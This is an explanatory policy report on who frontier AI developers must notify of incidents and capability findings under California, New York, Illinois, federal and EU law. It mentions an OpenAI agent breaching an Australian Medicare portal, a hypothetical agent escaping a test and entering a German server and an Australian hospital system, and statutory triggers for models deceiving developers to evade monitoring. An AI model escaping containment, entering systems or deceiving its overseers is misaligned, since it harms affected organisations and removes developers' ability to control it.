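# Which government must a frontier AI developer notify? Naming one national authority or the relevant bodies in each country

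## What is a government notification duty, and how can it say who must be told?

A government notification duty is an obligation to tell a government body about a specified event or finding. Nuclear operators, airlines and drug makers have long had such duties. Lawmakers are now extending them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes often set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both contain such a duty, and some companies have written looser versions into their own safety policies. In October 2026 the White House added its own demand after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed incidents involving government systems, as reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

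Any such duty needs a recipient, the body the developer must notify. Choosing one is routine when an event stays inside one country, but AI incidents often cross borders. Companies build most of the leading models in the United States and China, while the risks are worldwide (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes what can happen when the company chooses whom to tell. One of OpenAI's agents (an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare programme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox.

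### The parts of a duty

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They argue that nobody can enforce a reporting duty in practice unless it has an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe, and a consequence for failing to report. They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of incident reporting. Only six set a defined deadline, 19 state no consequence, and three have both a deadline and a consequence. Most of the 27 name a body to report to, which is unsurprising because a government writing rules for its own territory can pick one of its own agencies.

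The White House demand has other weaknesses. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the administration's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The demand also came before a reporting procedure was in place. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that about a week later Jay Clayton, who heads the task force behind the demand, was still calling the question of how companies report incidents a central priority for its work.

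The four-link chain leaves out who reports and what the report contains, and a penalty is only one thing that can follow a report. A fuller list has six parts: who reports, what triggers the report, when it is due, what it contains, who receives it, and what the recipient may do with it. The other five parts all affect the choice of recipient.

Whether a notification duty needs to spell out the recipient depends partly on who reports. South Korea's voluntary 2026 AI guidelines for the financial sector direct financial companies to report certain AI incidents to their existing supervisor, through a channel that predates the guidelines, so a bank already knows whom to notify. A foreign AI developer that holds no licence from that supervisor has no such relationship, so someone has to specify which authority it must notify.

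The trigger is the event or finding that activates the duty. Governments that lack a channel for reporting AI incidents often borrow one from data protection, cybersecurity or financial crime, and they keep its old trigger along with its recipient. Schwab and colleagues point out that a very serious AI incident may then not have to be reported, even though a suitable office exists to receive the report, if it leaked no personal data, interrupted no service and caused no banking activity that looks like crime.

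The recipient can also depend on the deadline. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) summarises SB 53 as giving a developer 15 days to report to one named state office, but 24 hours to alert "an appropriate authority" where people face imminent danger. An urgent alert needs to reach whoever can act, and a drafter cannot always know in advance who that will be.

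There is little agreement on what a notification should contain. Sidhu and colleagues compared three reporting templates and found that the European Commission's concentrates on identifying the product, with fields such as a serial number and software version. The template from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for much fuller technical documents. The one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, puts more weight on how people were using the system and which groups it affected. For a cross-border incident, the useful field is the one listing the countries whose people and systems were affected. Without it, the first recipient cannot tell who else needs to know.

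In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list four qualities of a good recipient: the ability to keep highly sensitive information secure, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and the independence to respond impartially. They doubted that one body would suit every kind of report, and suggested that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better recipients in their own fields. "The government" is therefore an incomplete answer even when everyone agrees on the country, because bodies within the same state differ in these qualities. For example, a national cyber agency can do far more than a ministry's press office with a report of an uncontrolled AI agent on a hospital network.

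The last part of a notification duty is what the recipient may do with the notice. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, drew on nine safety-critical industries and sorted the possibilities into information sharing, public disclosure, audit and regulatory action. They also found that few systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold companies to account, because the two goals require conflicting designs. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. The European Commission has tried to reduce this conflict by stating in its template for general-purpose models that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether that will hold in practice. Cross-border cases depend heavily on onward sharing,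 the power to pass a notice to other agencies or governments. A developer's choice of first recipient matters less if that recipient has this power and uses it, but is decisive if the law forbids onward sharing.

### Incident reports, capability notifications and voluntary sharing

People use "reporting" loosely for several things, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) usefully tries to separate them. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its scheme, information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, in several directions and based on trust. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a "designated government body or authority" after an event that meets set criteria.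 The law usually requires this notice, though a company may report voluntarily. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, and the developer's own teams mostly lead it.

The scheme has no separate category for capability notifications, which report that a model has reached, or is about to reach, a specified size or dangerous ability, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The Forum treats a briefing to an agency about a novel capability as voluntary information sharing, but capability notifications, like incident reports, can be either voluntary or compulsory. Kolt and colleagues describe an executive order by President Biden that required developers to give the US federal government information about the training of models above 10^26 operations, along with the results of tests in which people deliberately probed the models for dangerous behaviour. *The California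 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the order has since been rescinded.

A clause that sends notices to "the country where the harm occurred" works for incidents but identifies no recipient for a capability finding. An incident has victims, or at least computers that an agent entered, and those have a location. A capability finding, such as a test result showing that a model could help someone build a weapon, is tied to the developer's headquarters, the place of training and perhaps the markets where the company plans to sell, but no country has yet been harmed.

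Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Forum prefers voluntary reporting for most near misses because it argues that broad mandatory triggers obscure the important reports and discourage candour. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026 from a research organisation, instead recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Forum's members would have to file the mandatory reports, which is a reason to read its preference with some care. Its concern about volume is still fair, and the problem grows with the number of governments that must receive each notice.

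The Forum's brief also warns that information can fail to reach the people who most need it because nobody has been "clearly designated to receive or act on" it. This warning applies to every kind of notice.

### Five ways to identify the recipient

A drafter can specify who must be told in roughly five ways. The example clauses below are invented, and all concern the same kind of event, so only the recipient changes.

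| Way of identifying the recipient | Specimen clause | Names a country? | What the developer must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named national authority | "The developer shall report a serious incident to the National Cyber Agency of Country A." | Yes | Nothing |
| Home government | "The developer shall report a serious incident to the government of the country where it has its headquarters." | No | Which agency of that government |
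| "Relevant authorities", with no rule for finding them | "The developer shall report a serious incident to the relevant authorities." | No | Which countries count, and which agency in each |
| Rule based on a connecting factor | "The developer shall report a serious incident to the national cyber agency of each country where the incident caused harm." | No | Where the harm occurred |
| Central body that passes notices on | "The developer shall report a serious incident to the International Secretariat, which shall forward the report to every country concerned." | No | Nothing; the secretariat decides who else hears |

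A connecting factor is a fact that ties an event to a country and so determines which government must be notified. The home-government clause also relies on one, the location of the developer's headquarters, but it has its own row because it always leads to the same single country, whereas a rule based on harm may lead to several countries or to a different one with each incident.

Real texts are less clear-cut than the examples. The EU's AI Act directs developers of the most powerful models to report "to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities", which combines a named body with an open-ended group. In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" once a model needed more than the company's second tier of safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*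 (2025). This wording names the company's home country but not the agency. Google DeepMind's policy, which appears in a later edition of the same survey, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), refers to "appropriate government authorities" without specifying the country or the agency.

Which authorities a phrase like "competent authorities" refers to depends on the document it appears in. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to inform the "competent authorities" when they find illegal content. Because the rules are Chinese law, the phrase means Chinese authorities, and the provider only has to find the right office. When a company that operates worldwide uses a similar phrase in its published policy, the context doesn't identify a country, so the company can decide which authorities to notify and in which countries.

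If developers notify a central body, that body must work out which countries to tell. The secretariat in the specimen clause, for example, still needs a rule for deciding which countries are "concerned". Schwab and colleagues found no instrument in the twenty jurisdictions they studied that creates a body to combine reports from different developers, so no body there is assigned to receive reports of a failure that shows up only across several companies' models.

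The term "jurisdiction-neutral" is therefore ambiguous. In its narrow sense, it means wording that names no country and refers to "relevant" or "appropriate" authorities. But four of the five specimens name no country, and each sends the notice to a different recipient: a single government, every government whose territory suffered harm, an international office, or whomever the developer considers relevant. Two people can both ask for neutral wording and want incompatible things. Critics who call neutral wording vague are right about "relevant authorities", but a connecting factor can be exact without naming a country.

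### What "country of operation" can mean

One common neutral wording refers to the authorities "in each country of operation". This phrase is less precise than it sounds, because it has at least four meanings, and they produce very different lists of authorities to notify.

"Operating" in a country may mean having an office there. This definition is the easiest to check because company registers exist, but the resulting list of countries would reflect decisions about tax and recruitment more than risk. It would include a country with one small sales office but leave out a country with millions of users and no office.

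A developer could be said to operate where it trains its models. This reading suits capability notifications, because dangerous abilities first appear during training. But it leaves most governments uninformed, and it can give odd results, such as requiring a developer to notify a country where it rents a data centre but does no other business.

A third meaning is the countries where the company sells its service, which for an online product can be a very long list. It would include many of the states that Schwab and colleagues studied, which must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax" and which a rule based on headquarters would leave out. But this meaning is hard to apply to incidents during internal testing, because the model involved may have no customers yet. The drafter then has to choose between notifying no countries, because that model has no market,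 and notifying every country where the company sells its other products.

Finally, an AI system may be taken to operate wherever it causes harm. The developer would then have to notify the affected states, meaning the countries whose people, systems or territory the incident harmed or may harm. These states have the most obvious interest in being told, but nobody can list them in advance, and the developer may need days to identify them. The place of harm can also be unclear. For example, a server may be in one country, belong to a company in another and hold records about people in a third.

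### An example

In a hypothetical case, a developer with headquarters in California, an office in Ireland and users in 40 countries is running an internal test of a new agent. Its staff discover that the agent has got out of the test environment and entered a company's server in Germany and a system belonging to a hospital in Australia.

Which government should the developer tell, or which governments, and which office within each?

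## Which authorities must a developer notify under United States law?

In the United States, the clearest notification duties for frontier developers are in state law. Congress has passed no incident-reporting statute for frontier AI, so the laws that specify whom to notify are those of California, New York and Illinois. California's took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. The federal government has also made demands, and a bill before Congress would move most reporting to the federal government.

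### The event that triggers a report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a frontier developer to report every "critical safety incident" that involves one of its frontier models. The term covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
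2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test whose purpose is to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

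New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition, so all three states have the same high threshold. Only deception of the developer can qualify before anyone has suffered harm. In the hypothetical case, the developer's agent escaped from a test and entered a German company's server and an Australian hospital's system. If nobody was hurt and the damage was modest, the developer would have to report only if the agent had also deceived its monitors in the way the fourth item describes. Otherwise the developer may owe no report to any of the three states.

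SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second, slightly wider definition, under which the theft of model weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is injured. The chapter protects employees responsible for managing these risks when they report concerns to the state Attorney General, "a federal authority", or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore take a concern to a federal agency even when the company has no duty to notify that agency.

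### California's two recipients

California law names the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, as the authority a developer must notify of most critical safety incidents. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead disclose it within 24 hours to "an authority, including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency ...". The authority must be "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", but the California Legislature did not name an agency or country.

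One statute thus uses both kinds of wording. A report that arrives within 15 days is mainly useful for oversight, so it can always go to the same office. The right recipient of an urgent warning depends on the danger and may be a police force, a fire service or a public health department.

However, the clause leaves it unclear what the 24-hour duty requires. It does not limit the authority to California, or even to the United States. If the escaped agent were interfering with equipment in the Australian hospital, the Australian police would have jurisdiction there, and a police department in San Francisco could do little except pass the message on. But the clause ends with "as required by law", and a developer could argue that this refers only to disclosures that another law already requires. In that case, the clause adds very little.

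The duty is also only to tell *an* appropriate authority, so a developer could comply by making a single call. If patients in Australia and workers in Germany were both in danger, telling only one country's police would arguably be enough.

It is also not completely clear whether a developer that gives the 24-hour warning must still file the 15-day report. The better reading is that it must, because the 15-day duty covers "any" critical safety incident and an urgent call to the police would not inform the state office. But the 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, so a developer might conclude that the warning replaces the report.

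The state Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a failure to report, but only from a "large frontier developer", meaning one that together with its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not cover them. For large developers, the 15-day rule is much easier to enforce than the 24-hour rule because it names the recipient. The Attorney General can check whether the Office of Emergency Services received a report within 15 days. To show that a company broke the 24-hour rule by calling the wrong agency, the Attorney General would have to prove that the agency was not "appropriate".

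### What the California office learns and whom it can tell

The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and large frontier developers must also send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing.

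These summaries are the closest SB 53 comes to a capability notification, because they are due even if nothing has gone wrong. They can cover an unreleased model that the company uses in its own research. But a developer that discovers a dangerous ability the day after sending one summary could wait nearly three months before sending the next, and the duty covers only assessments that the company has made.

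The act does much less to get information from the office to other governments. The office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list includes no foreign government. The act provides only one route to the German company and the Australian hospital. The office or the Attorney General would have to decide to share a report with the federal government, which would then have to decide to pass it on.

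The onward-sharing clause also omits the summaries of internal-use risk. The office may give access to reports on internal use only to staff with a specific need to know. California could therefore hold a warning about a dangerous unreleased model but have no express power to send it to the federal government. A cautious official might treat the omission as a ban on sharing, though it is not necessarily one.

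A smaller gap is that the reporting form has no required field for the place of harm. The office must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can name the affected countries in the description but does not have to, so an official who wanted to alert those countries might first have to ask which ones they are.

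The public will see little of this material because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date.

### When a federal report can replace a state one

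SB 53 also has an equivalence clause, which lets a report made under one law satisfy another. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The federal text must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use this route declares its intention to the office. It then complies with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and it violates California law if it fails to meet that standard.

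The federal text does not have to require any report to California. The California Legislature was therefore willing to let the state stop receiving reports, provided that developers had to report to another American authority on terms at least as strict.

The inclusion of guidance documents could make normally non-binding guidance enforceable. For example, if the federal standards agency NIST published a voluntary reporting practice that was strict enough, California could designate it. A developer that chose to follow the practice instead of the state's rules would then face a state penalty for failing to follow it properly.

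The clause covers only federal texts, so a report to the European Union's AI Office cannot satisfy SB 53, and a developer with duties in both places must file twice. Filing in California also does not relieve the developer of duties under other laws. The act does bar cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so Los Angeles and San Francisco cannot each demand a report. Illinois similarly reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

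### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which describes the Act's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) contains the detailed reporting rules. Illinois adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act SB0315*.

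| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office within the Department of Financial Services | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (a single agency), and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
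| Imminent danger to life | An appropriate authority, within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Territorial reach | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No express limit on incident reports; registration applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in Illinois |
| Permitted onward sharing | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities", at the office's discretion | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
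| Can a federal report replace it? | Yes, if the state designates the federal rules | Yes, but New York must receive a copy at the same time | Yes, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits |
| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028) |

All three states name an office to receive ordinary reports but leave the "appropriate" authority for emergencies unnamed. They differ on which office they name. California chose an emergency agency, while New York chose its regulator of banks and insurers, which is used to supervising large companies but has no obvious expertise in biological weapons or rogue software.

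In Illinois, every report goes to an emergency agency and to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the penalty. This spares the Attorney General from waiting for another office to pass the report on. But Wei and Heim's point about conflicting goals fully applies, because a company that reports its mistake is reporting it directly to the office that could sue it. New York reduces this conflict a little, because its new office only has to "consider" sending a report to the Attorney General.

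A developer that has to write a report for New York and Illinois within 72 hours will probably report to California at about the same time, since it gains little from waiting another 12 days. If it does choose to wait, California could receive its report last even if most of the incident took place there.

#### Territorial reach

The three acts differ most in territorial reach. SB 53 has no clause limiting it to companies or models in California. On its face, it would require a developer in Beijing that trained a model above the computing threshold to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. It is much less clear whether California could enforce that duty against a company with no presence in the state.

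The New York State Senate instead limited the RAISE Act to models that are built or deployed at least partly in New York, or that are "operating" there. This connecting factor has the same ambiguity as "country of operation". The hypothetical developer's unreleased agent is harder to classify than a model on sale in New York. If the company built and tested the agent in California, the act may not cover it at all. If the agent then broke into a computer in Manhattan, a New York official would surely say that it was "operating" in New York, but the act does not define the word.

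#### Registration and contacts

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register by filing a disclosure statement. From January 2027, a large frontier developer that has not filed may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, even in part. The statement lists the company's names, its offices in the state, its major owners and three contact people. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

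Registration gives a developer and the state office a relationship like the one between a bank and its supervisor. The company knows where to send a report, and the office knows whom to call when a report is unclear or when it hears about an incident from somebody else. In both states, the main contact must also answer inquiries from "other governmental entities", which might help another government reach the company. But the public list of registered developers omits contact details, so that government would have to get them from the state office.

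#### Sharing and equivalence

New York's office has the widest power to pass information on. The New York State Senate allows it to send reports to "other governmental entities", without limiting the phrase to American ones. On a natural reading, this would let the office alert a regulator in Germany or Australia directly. The office may also share summaries of internal-use risk, which the onward-sharing clauses in California and Illinois do not cover. It may weigh factors such as the severity of the incident, the continuing risk and the need to coordinate with others. It may also decide not to share, and a foreign government has no right to be told.

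The equivalence clauses also differ on whether the state should still receive reports. New York will accept compliance with designated federal standards, but the developer must send the state a copy of each report when it files with the federal authorities. The Illinois General Assembly does not require a copy but demands more of the federal rules, including independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. A simple federal reporting rule could therefore be enough for California, and for New York if the developer also sends the state copies, but not for Illinois.

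### Federal demands without an act of Congress

The federal government first required frontier AI developers to report to it in October 2023, through President Biden's executive order on AI. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct parts of private industry for national defence. It made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for collecting the reports, which had to cover training, testing and how each company protected its model's weights.

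Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify their home government about the capabilities of models above a certain size. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but a state legislature must pass a new law to repeal an act like SB 53.

The White House's October 2026 demand, which came from Jay Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, concerns incidents rather than model size. It is weaker than the 2023 order because it has no penalties, means of enforcement or reporting procedure, whereas the 2023 order rested on a specific statute and assigned a specific department to collect reports.

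An administration can penalize companies for failing to report only if it has a statute that allows it, either an old one like the Defense Production Act or a new one from Congress. A developer may comply with an announced requirement even without such a statute, because few companies want a conflict with their home government, but it still needs to know which office to contact, what to send and by when.

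The demand also does not currently offer a convenient way to satisfy the state laws. The equivalence clauses in all three states accept guidance documents, so a federal text can qualify without being legally binding, but it must set reporting standards that a state office can compare with its own. The demand has no procedure or deadline, which leaves the office very little to compare. If federal officials later publish a detailed process, even a voluntary one, California and New York could designate it, while Illinois would still require the audits.

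### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal to write federal reporting into statute is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

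The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. The Commerce Department was also the recipient under the 2023 order, but the bill names a specific post within it.

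The Under Secretary would receive reports of many more events than the state offices do. The U.S. House of Representatives bill uses the four-part definition of a critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of its parts. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, as would any "loss of control". The hypothetical developer may have no duty to notify the states, but it would probably have to report its escaped agent to the Under Secretary even if the German company and the Australian hospital were unharmed.

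The bill would apply to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", including foreign companies that do business with the United States. It does not specify where the harm must occur.

A second reporting channel would apply to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to assess the developer's safety measures. If this organisation determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so the government could learn of the risk even if the developer did not report it.

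According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal possible on a fresh finding. The Secretary would therefore have the legal authority to respond to a warning, which is one of the four qualities that Kolt and colleagues look for in a recipient. Under the state laws, by comparison, the offices that receive reports can study them and pass them on, and an attorney general can sue over a breach.

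#### What would happen to the state recipients

In return, the bill would override state law on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, and incident reporting. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could then enforce the penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

This would add a recipient in Washington and change the recipients within each state. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office would no longer receive reports directly. Instead, the information would go to the state's attorney general, if that official had opted in. Emergency agencies would depend on the attorney general to tell them about dangerous incidents. The summary describes no role for foreign governments.

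According to Rep. Trahan's office, the bill prohibits states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. The same passage names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at, so the sponsors evidently intend to displace them, even though the word "new" alone might suggest that existing duties would survive. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it.

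The bill would probably also remove the 24-hour duty to alert an appropriate authority, since that duty is part of each state's incident-reporting rules. The sponsors' summary mentions no federal replacement. If the final text has none, the bill would give developers a clear federal recipient but remove the only duty that directs them to the local police or a health department in an emergency. General laws would remain in force, and some might require a call to the police, but they would be a weak substitute for a rule written for AI incidents.

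*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique of the bill, points to a different problem, which is that nothing in the bill makes the override of state law depend on the federal duties that are supposed to replace it. If a court struck down the transparency sections, the states could remain barred from filling the gap. The critique refers to lawsuits by NetChoice, a technology trade group that has challenged many state laws on free-speech grounds.

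The worry is reasonable, because American courts usually strike down only the unlawful part of a statute and leave the rest in force. But the danger is smaller for the question of whom a developer must notify. A duty to report confidentially to an agency is harder to challenge on free-speech grounds than a duty to publish, so the incident-reporting duty might survive even if courts struck down the transparency duties. Adding a sentence that links the two, as the critique proposes, would still be a simple precaution.

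The bill may also make authorities less likely to hear from employees. An earlier draft, from June 2026, included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the sponsors' summary of the July bill has no section on them. California's protections, which cover reports to a federal authority, would probably survive, because whistleblowing is not among the three areas the bill takes over from the states.

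#### Where the bill stands

Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space and Technology committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action after the referral. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could be combined with eleven others from the same package in time for a floor vote in December.

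If Congress has passed no law on the subject by 1 January 2027, a developer whose model causes a critical safety incident covered by all three state acts will have to notify four state offices: one in California, one in New York and two in Illinois.

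## Which authorities must a developer notify under European Union law?

Under the EU's AI Act, a frontier developer sends most of its notices to the European Commission, the Union's executive, whose AI Office supervises the most capable models. The 27 member states also have their own regulators, so the Act has to settle when a developer should notify a national authority. It identifies recipients in three ways. One article names the Commission, another names the AI Office and adds national authorities "as appropriate", and a third requires the report to go to the country where the incident occurred. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, added a variant for companies that build products on their own models.

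| What the company must report | Recipient | Who must hear next | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model has met, or will meet, the systemic-risk threshold | The Commission | The public, through a list of such models | 52 |
| A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national competent authorities | Nobody specified | 55 |
| A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | The market surveillance authority of each member state where it occurred | The Commission | 73 |
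| A serious incident involving a high-risk system that the company built on its own model | The AI Office | The authority of the member state where the company or its legal representative is situated | 75 |

The Act places these duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. A model with "systemic risk" is roughly equivalent to a "frontier model" in American law. A "high-risk" system is a product for a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants or controlling medical equipment, and it does not have to involve a frontier model.

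### Telling the Commission about a new model

Article 52 contains the Act's capability notification requirement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it. A company that plans a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends.

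The provider can use the notification to argue that its model is not among the most capable, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply, including the duty to report serious incidents under Article 55. If it disagrees, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Other governments can learn from the list that a model exists, but not what its developer told the Commission.

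Computing power is a crude trigger for notification, because Article 52 does not require a second notice if a developer later discovers that its model can help someone design a pathogen. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, fills some of this gap. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the relevant part of the Code, companies send a safety framework to the AI Office, which also receives the Article 52 notices. In it, they forecast dangerous ability by estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far.

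The independent experts who chaired the drafting of that chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Companies can easily find a recipient named in law, but that recipient still needs enough staff to read the notifications.

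### What "as appropriate" leaves open

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay. The provider must always send this information to the AI Office. The definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* show that the Act treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, so the Commission is the main recipient under both Articles 52 and 55.

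The rest of the clause is much harder to apply because it does not specify when a national authority should also receive the report, which country's authority that would be, or whether the company or the Commission decides. A developer could reasonably choose the state where the harm occurred, the state where it has its European office, or every state where customers use the model. It could also conclude that notifying the AI Office was enough.

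The term "national competent authorities" is narrower than "relevant authorities". In the Act, it means the bodies that a member state has designated to apply the Act, chiefly its market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law. A police force or a national cyber agency is included only if its government has given it that role. So even a developer that reads the clause broadly may send an urgent report to a product regulator. Neither the Act nor the Code has an equivalent of the American states' 24-hour reporting duty for emergencies.

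Official guidance does little to settle when a developer must notify a national authority. The Commission's FAQ repeats the phrase "as appropriate" without explaining it. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) concerns high-risk systems and does not address the Article 55 duty. The Code changes the wording to "as applicable". "As appropriate" calls for judgment about whether a national authority ought to be told, while "as applicable" suggests that some other rule decides whether it must be. Neither the Act nor the Code contains such a rule for model-level incidents. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but the Code does not use that word for national authorities.

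The filing system also makes it easier to notify the AI Office than national regulators. Providers must submit incident reports to the AI Office through a platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They use the same platform for Article 52 notifications and safety frameworks. A developer that wants to inform a German or French regulator has to contact that regulator separately.

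Article 55 also does not require the AI Office to forward the reports it receives. The Commission may well choose to tell a member state about a serious incident on its territory, but the state is not guaranteed to hear about it. The sensible interpretation is that a national authority is an "appropriate" recipient when the incident caused harm in its country, because Article 73 uses that factor for high-risk systems. But this is only an interpretation, and the Commission would have trouble penalising a company that reported promptly to the AI Office alone.

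### High-risk systems and the place of the incident

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authorities "of the Member States where that incident occurred". So if a faulty system injures people in Spain and Poland, the provider must report to the authorities in each country.

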